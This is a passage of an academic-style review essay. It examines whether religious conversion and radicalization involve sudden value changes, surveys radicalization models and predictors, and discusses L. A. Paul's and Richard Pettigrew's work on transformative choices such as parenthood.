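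Averages also don't show how much each person changed. The rise in benevolence in Hong Kong could mean that all 46 converts moved by a little under half a standard deviation, or that ten of them, about a fifth, changed a great deal, by two standard deviations, while the other 36 did not change at all. Changes in opposite directions can even cancel out. Jarrett reports that about half of the Hong Kong leavers became less depressed and anxious than the people who stayed, and about half became more so, so an average of the whole group could have suggested that leaving had no effect.

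Researchers can avoid this problem by counting the individuals who change a lot. Hui and colleagues found that converts were no more likely than non-converts to shift by half a standard deviation or more on a trait or a belief about society, but they did not report the same count for values. Half a standard deviation is a low threshold. If people's scores on two occasions correlate at 0.8, which is good for a questionnaire, about four in ten will differ by at least that much, even if the whole difference is measurement error. A count of large changes in values would need a higher threshold and more reliable scales.

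Another problem is that a change of religious label can mean several things. A panel study would count Mahler's change of religion as a conversion, although Ullmann-Margalit thought it could be an ordinary career decision. *Leaving the Catholic Church* describes a framework with four ways of leaving a religion: losing belief, losing emotional attachment, giving up its moral rules, and withdrawing from the community. A person can do one without the others. The review *Religious deconversion in adolescence and young adulthood* defines deconversion as any movement away from religion, which would include a teenager who starts attending services less often.

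Studies of affiliation also miss people who change deeply but keep the same affiliation. Hui and colleagues deliberately left out people who became more committed to a religion they already held. This criterion would exclude most of the churchgoers Stout and Dein interviewed, who described committing themselves to beliefs they had held passively for years.

People who drop out of a study may matter as much as those who stay. At the camps, those who left the study had started with much the same scores as those who completed it, but they may have changed differently afterwards. Bielefeld University reports that its researchers could re-interview only 53 participants from a deconversion study ten years later. People who have moved to a religious community, or broken with everyone they knew, may be especially hard to find.

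### How often conversion is a value jump

No study has counted value jumps among converts, so their frequency has to be inferred indirectly. Most recorded changes of affiliation are probably not value jumps. In Hong Kong, values changed modestly on average, and the Dutch converts changed mainly in religious practice. Hui and colleagues agree with a later review by Paloutzian, which called conversions that transform every part of a person's life "statistically rare". But a value jump could leave temperament and most beliefs unchanged.

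The samples are also too small to rule out a minority of large changes. If one conversion in twenty were a value jump, a group of 46 converts would contain two or three, which would barely affect the average. Even if researchers had checked each of the 46 and found no jump, the true share could still be as high as about 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The same result among the 181 Dutch converts would lower that limit to below 2 per cent, but that study reported on traits, well-being and religion, not values in general. The Hong Kong figures for benevolence would allow about a fifth of converts to have made a large jump, or somewhat more if the other converts declined as the comparison groups did.

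## How people are radicalized, and how they leave

People can join a violent group, like a church, without changing their values, so researchers on radicalization try to distinguish extreme opinions from extreme actions. Much of their work was done after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and concerns Muslims in Western countries who turned to jihadist violence, so it may apply less well to other movements.

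### Two pyramids

*Understanding Political Radicalization* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2017) describes radicalization as two pyramids, one of opinion and one of action. Each has four levels, and fewer people reach the higher ones.

| Level | Opinion | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Feel a personal moral duty to take up violence for the cause | Break the law in ways that target civilians (terrorists) |
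| Third | Justify violence for the cause | Break the law for the cause (radicals) |
| Second | Believe in the cause but do not justify violence | Take legal political action (activists) |
| Base | Do not care about the cause | Do nothing for it |

People can skip levels in either direction, and someone's place in one pyramid does not settle their place in the other.

In polls, at least five per cent of Muslims in the United States and Britain said that suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was often or sometimes justified, which comes to about 50,000 adults in each country. Perhaps hundreds took part in jihadist action. McCauley and Moskalenko conclude that 99 per cent of people with radical ideas never act. These rough figures show only that few had acted by the time of the count, and some of the others may do so later.

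Extreme thoughts seldom lead to extreme actions in other areas of life either. About 45 per cent of college students report having had suicidal thoughts, but only 5 per cent ever attempt suicide. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Why does radicalization usually not lead to terrorist violence* adds practical reasons. Members of an extremist group may expect fundraising, recruitment or elections to achieve more than violence, and many are unwilling to risk death or a long prison sentence. Others lack an opportunity. Humam al-Balawi, who killed himself in an attack on a CIA base in Afghanistan, had preached jihad on the internet for months, but did nothing violent until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan.

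People also turn to violence without holding extreme opinions. According to McCauley and Moskalenko, some want status, an escape from their problems, or revenge for a personal wrong. Some follow a friend or relative who is already a militant, and some take part in acts that each go slightly further than the last. Marc Sageman, who studied 172 participants in anti-Western jihad, found that family and friendship ties were central to how they became involved. He also described people who took up the ideology only after joining.

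Researchers disagree about how common this is. Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, think radical beliefs probably underlie almost all radical violence. The disagreement may be partly about timing, since a person who joins for a friend's sake may well absorb the group's beliefs before taking part in an attack.

In 2010, Bartlett, Birdwell and King compared 58 terrorists inspired by al-Qaeda with 28 non-violent Muslim radicals from the same five countries. Both groups felt excluded to some degree, distrusted the government and hated Western foreign policy. The terrorists had a shallower understanding of Islam and loathed Western society, while the radicals were more likely to have been to university, held a job and joined political protests. The samples were small, and the researchers interviewed most of the radicals but relied mainly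 on court records and news reports for the terrorists. Still, the comparison is evidence against the idea that terrorists are simply the most devout radicals.

### Moghaddam's staircase

The psychologist Fathali Moghaddam put opinion and action into a single sequence, which he compared to a staircase that narrows towards the top. King and Taylor (2011), in *The Radicalization of Homegrown Jihadists*, describe its six floors:

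- On the ground floor, people compare their group with others and feel that it is unfairly deprived, whatever its objective circumstances.
- On the first floor, they look for ways to improve its position. They are less likely to go further if they can rise in society, or have a say in decisions that they consider fair.
- On the second floor, people who have found no such way direct their anger at a target, mainly the United States, which may not be the real cause of the injustice.
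- On the third floor, they meet others who think alike, and together they come to see terrorism as morally justified.
- On the fourth floor, they join a terrorist group, take on a role such as fundraiser or bomb-maker, and divide the world firmly into good and evil.
- On the fifth floor, conformity and obedience help them to carry out an attack.

In the staircase model, nobody can skip a floor, so an observer who knew what to look for would have plenty of warning. Sageman's recruits don't fit this order, because they joined first and believed later. McCauley and Moskalenko also object that the move from the third floor to the fourth, where opinion turns into action, is just one more step in the model, although it is the one most people never take.

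King and Taylor compared the staircase model with four others, three of which also describe a sequence. They noted that there was very little data on the psychology of people who radicalize, though many theories claimed to describe the exact stages. Their review did find support for one part of the staircase, the feeling that one's group is worse off than others.

### The quest for significance

Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues explain extremism by people's need to matter and be respected. Their *significance quest* theory has three parts: need, narrative and network.

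Most people balance this need against others, such as safety and comfort. Kruglanski, Jasko and colleagues' *To the Fringe and Back* argues that extremism begins when one need comes to dominate the rest. A man who has lost his job and been humiliated may want respect so badly that he stops caring about the things that used to restrain him, such as his family or his own safety.

Someone who lacks significance may turn to generosity as well as to violence. *Quest for Significance and Violent Extremism* (Jasko, LaFree and Kruglanski, 2016) cites an experiment on people who identified strongly with a peace movement. Those who were unsure whether the movement accepted them gave it more money than those who felt certain.

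In *Making violent extremists*, Kruglanski, Jasko and colleagues argue that the ideological narrative directs this need by offering a collective cause through which a person can gain significance and presenting violence as a suitable means. A network of people who believe the narrative then keeps it in the person's mind and makes it seem morally acceptable.

Jasko and colleagues tested the theory on 1,496 people who had radicalized in the United States, from the far left, the far right and radical Islamist groups. Each had committed an ideologically motivated crime, joined a designated terrorist organization or had ties to a violent group. About 62 per cent of the cases involved violence, such as murder or armed robbery, and the rest were non-violent, such as tax fraud. Coders used court documents and press reports to record economic failures, troubled relationships, and abuse or trauma.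 Economic losses, social losses and having radical friends each predicted violence, but having radical relatives did not.

These findings concern the step from extremism to violence. Everyone in the sample was already involved in an extreme cause, so the comparison cannot show whether a loss of significance first drew them to it. The researchers also measured outward hardships such as unemployment, not the feeling of insignificance, and an unemployed person might instead turn to violence because he has less to lose. Data on employment were missing for 57 per cent of the sample, and data on whether people had achieved their aspirations were missing for 90 per cent, so the researchers had to estimate the missing values statistically.

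### The radicalization puzzle

Hafez and Mullins (2015), in *The Radicalization Puzzle*, accept that radicalization is usually gradual, but found no evidence in the research for an orderly process. They compare it to a jigsaw puzzle with four kinds of piece:

- grievances, such as discrimination, anger at a state's foreign policy or a personal loss;
- networks of friends and relatives through whom extreme ideas spread;
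- ideologies, which turn grievances into a political critique, justify violence and promise heroic redemption;
- enabling environments, such as the internet, prisons or foreign training camps.

These factors combine in no fixed order. A friend may supply the ideology that makes sense of an old grievance, or a new ideology may teach someone to see a grievance they had never felt. Different combinations can also lead to different behaviours. *Risk of What and Why?*, a British study, examined the case files of just under 500 people in Channel, a government programme for people whom officials consider susceptible to violent extremism. It traced different routes to behaviours such as preaching, financing terrorism and planning an attack.

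McCauley and Moskalenko answer that a process need not be orderly. They draw on a 2006 paper by Taylor and Horgan, who used "process" to mean actions and reactions that affect each other. For example, terrorists attack, a government responds, and its response provokes more people into joining the terrorists. Nobody can predict where this will lead. This part of the dispute is mostly about what "process" means. The puzzle account has a greater problem, which is that it is hard to refute. Nearly every terrorist will have had some grievance, some contacts, some beliefs and access to the internet, but so have a great many peaceful people.

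### What predicts radicalization

The meta-analysis by Wolfowicz and colleagues combined 127 studies from 20 countries, with 206 samples between them. It covered three outcomes: attitudes that justify violence, intentions to use it, and violent behaviour. Some of the average correlations were:

| Factor | Attitudes | Intentions | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quest for significance | 0.14 | 0.11 | – |
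| Having converted to a religion | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.01* |
| Unemployment | 0.05 | 0.06* | 0.19 |
| Anger | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.20* |
| Deviant or radical peers | 0.17 | – | 0.30 |
| Criminal record | 0.29 | – | 0.35 |
| Radical attitudes | – | 0.48 | 0.30 |

An asterisk marks a result that chance could easily explain, and a dash means that the review gave no figure.

Radical attitudes and radical behaviour correlate at 0.30. Squaring that figure gives the share of the differences between people that the two measures have in common, about 9 per cent. This fits the two pyramids well, because opinion and action are related but far from the same. Religious converts were slightly more likely to justify violence, but no more likely to commit it. Earlier imprisonment had the strongest correlation with violent behaviour, at 0.63, though this came from only two samples.

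The shared part is 1 or 2 per cent for the quest for significance, yet Obaidi and Kunst (2025) describe the need for significance as a core driver of violent extremism. The two are compatible, because the theory predicts violence only when need, narrative and network combine. A need that also makes people generous should correlate weakly with violence by itself. If the theory is defended this way, the best evidence for it would be studies that measure all three in the same people, including people who never became extremists.

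Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions*, took the twelve strongest correlates of radical intentions from this meta-analysis and tested them against each other. They surveyed 10,407 people in 40 countries. Participants were Muslims in Muslim-majority countries, Hindus in India, and mostly supporters of the governing party elsewhere. Three factors stood out after the researchers allowed for the overlap between all twelve. The figures are the average rise in radical intentions for each one-unit rise in the factor, within a country:

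- *Moral neutralization*, or finding ways to justify violence (0.42).
- *Obsessive passion*, a rigid attachment to a cause that a person cannot easily put aside, even when it conflicts with their other values (0.29).
- *Perceived discrimination* against one's group (0.24).

The result for discrimination is useful because the earlier evidence was thin. In the meta-analysis, its correlation with radical intentions came from 115 people and could easily have been zero. The result for moral neutralization is less surprising than it looks, because people who say violence for a cause is justified are naturally more likely to say they would use it. The factor may therefore be close to a restatement of the outcome.

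Bélanger and colleagues also questioned 80 jihadists in Spanish prisons. Moral neutralization and obsessive passion again went with a greater willingness to use violence, while the link with discrimination was weaker and uncertain. In the 40 countries, knowing which party or religion someone supported added little, which suggests that similar attitudes accompany extremism in very different movements.

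In the large survey, radical intentions varied little across low levels of moral neutralization but were much higher above a certain point. A later section covers mathematical models with two stable states, which can produce a similar jump. But each participant answered only once, so the results compare different people and do not show anyone crossing a threshold.

### How long it takes

Researchers need dated signs of radicalization to measure how long it takes. *Toward a Behavioral Model of Homegrown Radicalization Trajectories* (2016) used 24 behavioural cues to estimate the order of events and their average duration in 68 American terrorism offenders. A later study, *Radicalization Trajectories*, tested a four-phase model from the New York Police Department against dated biographies of American jihadist offenders and found sequences of behaviour that reliably preceded terrorist crimes.

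Such timelines start with the first behaviour recorded in a court document or another public source, so they can miss earlier private changes. They also cover only people whom the authorities identified as offenders, which leaves out people who showed the same early signs and then lost interest, and people who are still radicalizing slowly. The average time among offenders is therefore not a reliable forecast for someone who shows the first signs.

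Individual cases of radicalization can be very quick. Bastiaens (2025), in *Seeing through Troubled Water*, discusses an attacker who showed signs of religious radicalization only two weeks before the attack. The radicalization looks extremely fast if it is dated by ideology alone, but the planning seems to have begun earlier, so the attacker apparently intended to attack before adopting the ideology that seemed to explain it.

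### A concept made for policy?

Coolsaet (2024) writes in *Radicalisation and countering radicalisation* that people began to explain terrorism by "radicalization" only after the attacks of 2001, and especially after those in Europe in 2004 and 2005. The questions behind the concept are as old as terrorism. The psychologist John Horgan suggested in 2012 that attention had turned to radicalization because terrorism was too hard to predict. Radicalized people outnumber terrorists, so they seem easier to find.

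This research is openly linked to policy. Police analysts wrote the New York model, and the US Department of Homeland Security supported McCauley and Moskalenko's research. Hafez and Mullins tied their definition to terrorism because the people most interested in the subject are counterterrorism specialists. These links may explain why researchers have put more effort into detecting future terrorists than into measuring changes in values, though they don't make the findings false.

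The choice of cases is a more serious problem. Many researchers start with known terrorists and look for what they had in common. One study of 117 jihadists from the United States and Britain found that political grievance was their strongest common feature, but acknowledged that many peaceful Muslims might share it. Wolfowicz and colleagues rejected 76 studies for their methods, usually because everyone in the sample had the same outcome. Pilkington, in *Resisting Radicalisation?*, asks why so few researchers have studied people whose radicalization stalls, stops or changes direction.

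McCauley and Moskalenko reply that abandoning the word would achieve nothing, because a new one would soon replace it. They propose separate theories for opinion and action. They also criticize the Department of Homeland Security for counting people who merely support violence as violent extremists, saying this multiplies the enemy by a hundred. Separating opinion from action answers the charge that the concept confuses ideas with violence, but not the objection about the choice of cases. To answer that objection, researchers need comparison groups like the one in Bartlett's study, but only ten of the 206 samples in the meta-analysis came from studies designed this way.

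Even good warning signs would mostly pick out people who would never turn to violence. Suppose 500 out of 50,000 people with extreme opinions will eventually do so. A test that flagged 90% of them and 10% of the others would pick out 450 people who would become violent and 4,950 who would not.

### Leaving a group and giving up its values

*Disengagement* means no longer taking part in violence or leaving the group. *Deradicalization* means giving up the opinions that justified the violence. Either can happen without the other, just as people can leave a religious community and keep their faith.

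Members may disengage for purely practical reasons. A group may give up attacks but keep its aims if it decides it can gain more from elections. Deradicalization doesn't have to change a person's values either. A militant who concludes that bombing harms his cause has changed his mind about tactics, but may care about the cause as much as before.

People may stay in a radical group for different reasons than they joined. The sociologist Donatella della Porta studied underground groups of Italian and German leftists, Italian rightists, Basque nationalists and jihadists. She found that small cells cut off from their sympathizers became more extreme, and came to care more about protecting and avenging their members than about the original cause. A member might lose faith in the cause but stay for the sake of his comrades. Hafez and Mullins add that peer pressure within a network makes it harder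 to leave. So removing the grievance that first drew someone in may not be enough to make them leave.

Significance quest theory gives more reason to expect people to return. In *To the Fringe and Back*, Kruglanski and colleagues argue that few people can let one need dominate all the others for long. If they are right, people should eventually feel the neglected needs again, and someone who gained respect through a job or a family would have less reason to stay. The cells della Porta describes may be an exception, because their isolation cuts members off from these other sources of respect.

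Follow-up data are weak evidence of how often people reverse. Reoffending rates among released prisoners measure disengagement, but a man who doesn't reoffend may have changed his values or may only fear going back to prison. Measuring deradicalization requires asking the same people about their opinions repeatedly, and only nine of the 206 samples in the meta-analysis were followed over time. Wolfowicz and colleagues noted that these studies left little time between questionnaires and that the answers changed little. Radical attitudes may therefore be fairly stable in the short term, but this is poor evidence about militants who leave a group years later.

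Bélanger and colleagues' study of prisoners shows that people with violent pasts can differ in how willing they are now to use violence. The researchers questioned the prisoners only once, so it's unclear whether the less willing changed in prison or were never very committed.

### New values or new enemies

Radicalization involves a value jump only if the person's values changed quickly. In many of the best-described cases, the person's old values, combined with a new belief, enemy, loyalty or opportunity, are enough to explain what they did.

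Quintan Wiktorowicz's study of al-Muhajiroun, a British Islamist group, describes people who were radicalized by a new belief. Activists came to accept their leader, Omar Bakri Mohammed, as the one legitimate interpreter of Islam, along with his claim that salvation depended on supporting jihad. Taking great risks then became rational for someone who already wanted salvation more than anything else. People who come to believe that the West is at war with Islam have a new enemy, but they may have cared about other Muslims all their lives. Someone who follows a brother into a militant group is acting on a loyalty they had before they encountered the group's doctrine.

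People's actions can change very suddenly without a sudden change in their values. Clayton Waagner, an American opponent of abortion, twice shut down abortion clinics across the country with anthrax threats. According to McCauley and Moskalenko, he turned to radical action when he held his stillborn granddaughter and thought of all the similar bodies lost to abortion. They attribute this to an unusual degree of sympathy, a value he probably already had. Al-Balawi's opportunities changed more than his opinions, and the attacker Bastiaens describes may have adopted an ideology to justify something already planned.

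The better candidates for value jumps are people for whom a cause displaces nearly everything else. In the third phase of the New York police model, a person gives up self-serving goals for the goal of protecting or avenging Muslims. If Rokeach was right that people change their values by reordering them, this is a large change even if the person already cared about other Muslims. It would be a value jump if it happened within weeks and then lasted for years. Members of della Porta's cells may change just as much when their commitment shifts from the cause to their comrades, but this shift develops as they live in isolation, so it could equally be gradual drift.

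Zakaria Amara's family remembered him as a class clown whom all the teachers loved. In 2009 he pleaded guilty to leading a terrorist training camp in Canada and buying three tons of fertilizer for bombs. He had clearly changed a great deal, but a description of him at school and a list of his crimes are not enough to tell whether his values changed suddenly, changed slowly, or stayed much the same while he came to believe that they required violence.

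## Transformative experiences and choices that change one's values

Someone deciding whether to have a child or emigrate can usually see that the decision might change what they care about, whereas converts often feel compelled and radicals may not notice how far they have moved. L. A. Paul argues that people facing such a decision cannot choose rationally in the way most people think they should, because they can't know what the experience will be like until they have had it, and it may change the preferences by which they would judge it.

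### Parents and vampires

Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, starts from the usual advice to people thinking of having a child, which is to imagine life as a parent and life without children, then choose the one that seems better. This is an informal version of decision theory. To choose between two actions, a person lists the possible outcomes of each, estimates the value and probability of each outcome, multiplies the two, and adds up the results for each action. For example, a bet with an even chance of winning $105 or losing $100 has an expected value of 0.5 × 105 − 0.5 × 100, or $2.50. Rough estimates are good enough for everyday decisions, but the calculation needs some value for every outcome.

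Paul thinks that a childless person deciding whether to have a child can't assign a value to being a parent. She compares this person to Mary, a scientist in a 1986 thought experiment by Frank Jackson. Mary has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and has learned every scientific fact about colour. When she leaves and sees something red, she still learns what seeing red is like. Until then, she can't tell whether red will delight or frighten her, or how strongly. Paul argues that people who haven't had a child similarly don't know what it is like to see and hold their own newborn, or which feelings and desires will follow.

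Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, who reject this argument, set it out in steps:

1. Some decisions, including whether to have a child, may lead to an experience of a kind that the person has never had.
2. The person does not know beforehand what that experience would be like.
3. Someone who does not know what an experience would be like cannot rationally judge how valuable it would be for them.
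4. Someone who cannot judge this cannot rationally choose between an option that leads to the experience and one that does not.

If all four are true, deciding not to have a child is no more rational than deciding to have one, because the person would have to compare childlessness with something they can't evaluate. Paul would count a correct guess as luck.

Rules for choosing under ignorance, when the probabilities are unknown, do not solve the problem because they still require knowing how good or bad the outcomes are. A cautious diner can pick the dish whose worst outcome is least bad, and an optimistic diner can pick the dish whose best outcome is best. Someone who has never tasted Vegemite, the Australian yeast spread, or anything like it can't use either rule to decide whether to have it on toast.

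People can choose on other grounds. Paul points out that couples used to have children because they needed an heir or more workers on the farm. She doesn't object to the logic, but thinks the unknown experience might be so good or so bad that it outweighs all such reasons.

The second part of the argument concerns changing preferences, and Paul's best-known example is becoming a vampire. In it, all your friends have become vampires and love it. You can't know what it is like without becoming one, and you can't predict what you will want afterwards. In a passage that Dougherty and colleagues quote, a new vampire who expected to live on chicken blood finds it disgusting and craves human blood, though vampire society disapproves of drinking it. Paul thinks parenthood has the same structure. A woman who now cares most about travel and her career might, as a mother, care far more about her child,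 and it is unclear whether she should choose by her current preferences or by those she would acquire.

Paul's argument challenges only people who want to choose by imagining their future, which is how she thinks people in modern Western societies expect to decide whether to have a child. In a survey of the debate, *Transformative Experience*, Villiger (2024) notes that Paul treats decision theory as a guide to how people should deliberate. Many economists use it only to check whether a person's choices are consistent. By that standard, having a child is rational as long as the parent's preferences do not contradict each other.

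### Similar experiences and imagination

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several critics who deny that parenthood is as unknowable as colour is for Mary. Elizabeth Harman thinks a person can learn something about parenthood by caring for a much younger sibling or watching a close friend become a parent. Meena Krishnamurthy makes a similar argument about babysitting and raising a cat. Nathaniel Sharadin points to predictable hardships, such as being short of sleep and money, that many people, including graduate students, have already experienced.

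Paul replies that looking after other people's children is too different from having one's own, partly because it does not set off the same hormonal changes. She also replies to Harman that if someone did learn enough from earlier experience to know what parenthood is like, then becoming a parent was not transformative for that person, because the transformation had already happened.

The second reply protects Paul's definition but weakens her conclusion. If parenthood is transformative only for people without enough relevant experience, the argument no longer covers everyone who is deciding whether to have a child. An eldest daughter who brought up three brothers might be able to choose in the ordinary way, while an only child who has never held a baby could not. We would have to find out how many people are in each position, and it is hard for anyone to know which one they are in.

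Amy Kind argues that transformative experiences differ from ordinary ones only in degree. Most people can imagine babysitting for the first time, and someone with a good imagination could build on that, step by step, to imagine parenthood. Nomy Arpaly attributes failures of imagination to details that do not occur to us. Few people have considered that coffee would be cold by the time it reached a giraffe's stomach, but they could work it out.

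Paul (2019), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, agrees that people can train their imagination but doubts that this will help them much. She suggests telling a veteran that you know what fighting in Vietnam was like because you have seen a graphic film about it. The example is persuasive, but it shows only that a film does not teach everything about war. A person can still know enough about combat to want to avoid it. Kind's method seems to work better for some experiences than others. A person born deaf has no smaller version of hearing to build from, whereas a prospective parent has spent years around families.

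According to Villiger, a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli (2022) found that people were no worse at forecasting their feelings about transformative outcomes than about familiar ones. This is a problem for the view that new experiences are especially hard to imagine. But people often forecast their feelings about familiar outcomes badly, so their forecasts about transformative ones may also be poor. Even a correct forecast of happiness does not show that a person foresaw what they would come to value.

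### Advice from people who have changed

Dougherty and colleagues accept that nobody can fully know in advance what a new experience is like. They reject the third step, because knowing what an experience is like is different from knowing how good it is. Most people have never been tortured or spent a year in solitary confinement, yet they can rationally judge that both would be terrible.

Their main example is the Mystery Closet, a funfair attraction that gives people an experience they have almost certainly never had. Entry is free, and all of its thousands of customers say they greatly valued the experience. Mary has no idea what happens inside, but it would be rational for her to go in. Mixed reports can also be useful. If half of those who try durian, a strong-smelling fruit, quite like it and the other half find it slightly nauseating, she can give each reaction a probability of 0.5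 and decide how much risk she wants to take.

People can also learn about value by watching behaviour. Anyone who sees a dog race along a beach with its tail wagging can tell that it is enjoying itself, without knowing what it is like to be a dog. A kindergarten teacher who loves looking after children has some reason to expect that he would enjoy being a father.

The critics also point out how much Paul's argument would rule out. A first date has a small chance of leading to parenthood, so someone who could not assign a value to parenthood could not calculate the expected value of going. Nearly every decision could lead to a new experience. If the argument made all of these decisions impossible to reason about, that would be a good reason to suspect one of its steps.

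Paul told Dougherty and colleagues that accepting testimony could be rational in cases like the Mystery Closet. She thinks big decisions are harder because people who have made them disagree widely about how good the outcome was. Her critics reply that conflicting evidence is a familiar difficulty and has nothing to do with whether the experience is new. Someone choosing between two ordinary jobs may also get contradictory advice.

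Sarah Moss defends Paul's conclusion differently, by asking what it takes to know a probability. Suppose half of all people who give birth describe it as miraculous, but only 10 per cent of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who might decline one does not know that her chance is 50 per cent, because she may belong to the group with the lower figure. Parents differ in so many ways that a prospective parent can rarely rule out belonging to an exceptional group of this kind.

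This limits what surveys can tell an individual, but as an argument against relying on them, it may apply too broadly. A patient deciding whether to have an operation can't rule out belonging to an unusual group either, and most people would still think it rational to use the overall success rate until better figures were available.

Paul's most important reply is about authenticity. She imagines Sally, who has always believed that having a child would make her happy but decides against it only because surveys predict otherwise. Paul finds this bizarre because she thinks Sally has ignored her own preferences. Dougherty and colleagues disagree, arguing that Sally still wants what is best by her own preferences and has found better evidence about how to get it. They seem right about this case, where Sally's preferences stay the same and only her forecast changes.

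Their answer works less well when the experience changes what a person wants. Paul compares the happy testimony of vampires to that of people who have had a frontal lobotomy. Even if everyone seems content after the operation, that doesn't give a healthy person a good reason to have one. The reports may be sincere and may be an accurate guide to how she would feel, but the operation has changed the standards of the people giving them. The Mystery Closet avoids this problem because its customers apparently leave with the same preferences they had before.

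The part of Paul's argument about changing preferences is stronger than the part about not knowing what an experience is like. Testimony can often make up for that missing knowledge, but a person can't learn from it how much their future preferences should count.

### Choosing in order to discover

Paul proposes that people deciding whether to become parents should ask whether they want to discover what that life is like and who they would become, rather than whether they would be happier. Someone who wants this can choose parenthood rationally, because they are acting on a preference they have now. Someone who would rather keep their present life and self can rationally decline, even if they accept that they would have been happier as a parent. Paul thinks this explains why it is wrong to tell people who do not want children that they don't know what is good for them.

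Villiger reports that this proposal "found little favor" with other philosophers, and gives three reasons. First, if an unknown experience can be good or bad enough to outweigh an heir or help on the farm, as Paul argues, it can also outweigh the value of discovery. Second, it is unclear what kind of value discovery has. If that value depends on what the experience is like, nobody can assess it beforehand, and if it doesn't, it is one more known consideration, which Paul has already said are not enough. Third, discovery does not help someone choose between two transformative options, such as having a child and joining a religious order, because either would reveal a new life.

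Another objection, a moral one, is that having a child to find out what parenthood is like takes no account of the child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Paul could say the same of anyone who has a child for their own happiness. That is true, but both reasons then seem inadequate. The proposal seems better suited to deciding whether to spend a year abroad than to deciding whether to become responsible for another person.

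In Unraveling Behavior's *The Psychology of Life's Most Important Decisions*, the psychologist Shahar Hechtlinger explains that researchers know little about how people make transformative decisions, because most experiments on choice use small problems such as bets for money. She and her colleagues searched books, blogs and news articles for traces of real decisions. Some people imagine an ideal self, or themselves at the end of their life, and choose from that point of view. In a later study, she found that people often used simple strategies for themselves but recommended more complex ones to others.

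### Pettigrew's weighted sum

Richard Pettigrew keeps decision theory and adds information to it. He describes the idea in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), an Open for Debate essay named after his 2019 book, which he wrote after a long time trying to decide whether to adopt a child.

Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, explains that the first of the method's two parts deals with ignorance. A person who does not know how much they will value parenthood can use testimony and statistics to assign a probability to each of several possible answers. Uncertainty about their future values then enters the calculation in the same way as uncertainty about the weather.

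In the second part, which deals with change, Pettigrew treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, each with its own values. The present self decides on behalf of the whole group. An option's score is the sum of the values that the selves give it, each multiplied by the weight that self deserves.

For example, suppose that a woman is deciding whether to have a child. Childlessness is worth 10 to her now and would be worth 10 to her later self as well. Parenthood is worth only 4 to her now, but 14 to the parent she would become. If her present self has a weight of *w*, between 0 and 1, and her later self has the rest, the scores are:

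- Childlessness: 10*w* + 10(1 − *w*) = 10
- Parenthood: 4*w* + 14(1 − *w*) = 14 − 10*w*

Parenthood wins if *w*, the weight on her present self, is below 0.4. With equal weights it scores 9 and loses, and with *w* at 0.3 it scores 11 and wins. She could therefore rationally choose to have a child she does not now want, if she gives her future self enough weight.

Pettigrew thinks that a person may also owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for them. Suppose that the woman gave up a great deal for her career in her twenties, when she would have valued childlessness at 10 and parenthood at 0. If her past self has a weight of 0.1, her present self 0.3 and her later self 0.6, parenthood scores 9.6 and loses to childlessness. Without the past self, and with the other two still weighted one to two, parenthood would score about 10.7 and win.

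She also cannot be certain that her values will change. If there is a probability *p* that she will come to value parenthood at 14, and she otherwise continues to value it at 4, parenthood scores 4 + 10*p*(1 − *w*). It is then the better option only if *p*(1 − *w*) is more than 0.6. If *p* is 0.8, the weight *w* on her present self would have to be below 0.25.

Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, notes that gradual and abrupt changes in values can lead to different results, even if the person ends up with the same values. The woman's later self can be treated as ten equally weighted selves, one for each of the next ten years. If her valuation of parenthood jumps to 14 at the birth, the average over the ten years is 14. If it rises by one point a year, from 5 in the first year to 14 in the tenth, the average is 9.5, and childlessness comes out ahead however little weight her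 present self gets. A longer period would favour parenthood again, because more of her years would come after the change was complete.

### Weights, scales and strangers

Pettigrew gives reasons for counting other selves but does not say exactly how much each should count. He thinks the present self may give its own values a bit more weight, and that the duties to past and future selves leave a lot of room for choice. In the example, the decision depends on whether *w* is above or below 0.4, and a reasonable person could set it on either side.

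In the lobotomy case, the result depends heavily on the weights. If ordinary life is worth 10 to a person both now and later, and life after the operation is worth 0 to them now but 40 to the contented patient, the operation wins whenever the weight on the present self is below 0.75. Someone who uses the method to reject the operation therefore needs a reason to give the patient's values very little weight, and the calculation itself doesn't provide one.

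According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul made two main criticisms of the method in 2022. The first is that Pettigrew treats future selves as if they were other people. His sum closely resembles the methods economists use to combine many individuals' preferences into a group decision. But someone considering whether to have a child is deciding about her own life from her own point of view, and she does not usually think of her future self as a stranger whose interests she must weigh fairly.

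Pettigrew could answer that this is the best a person can do if, as Paul maintains, they can't imagine their future self from the inside. People already make some decisions this way, such as how much to save for a retirement they can barely picture. Still, Paul has identified a real drawback. A woman who does not want a child, but has one because her future self's preferences outweigh her present ones, may feel that someone else has made the decision.

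Paul's second criticism is that the numbers might not be comparable. Pettigrew measures each self's values by the gambles it would accept, using a method from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. In Randell's example, a person sets the best outcome at 10 and the worst at 0. If they consider a middling outcome for certain equal in value to a gamble with a 75 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 25 per cent chance of the worst, the middling outcome is worth 7.5.

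This gives the proportions within one self's scale but not the size of its units relative to another self's. Suppose we double the later self's numbers, so that childlessness is worth 20 to her and parenthood 28. Both selves would still accept exactly the same gambles, but parenthood is now recommended if *w* is below about 0.57 instead of 0.4. With equal weights, the recommendation therefore changes from childlessness to parenthood.

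Pettigrew proposes a way of matching the scales to each other, but studies of how people with disabilities judge their own welfare suggest that such comparisons are difficult. Rachael Briggs instead gives priority to the preferences a person actually comes to have over those they would have had in a life they did not choose. But this account also has to compare a person's preferences at different times.

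Randell objects instead that measuring value by gambles assumes a chance matters only because of what it might bring, when risk can be part of what makes an experience valuable. Mountaineers would not value climbing in the same way if it were perfectly safe, so the gambles they accept may not show how much a climb is worth to them. Randell thinks many transformative choices are similar. A new teacher, for instance, risks becoming as jaded as some of their colleagues, and may be proud of having avoided this. The objection seems more convincing for mountaineering than for parenthood, since few people would value having a child less if there were no chance of regretting it.

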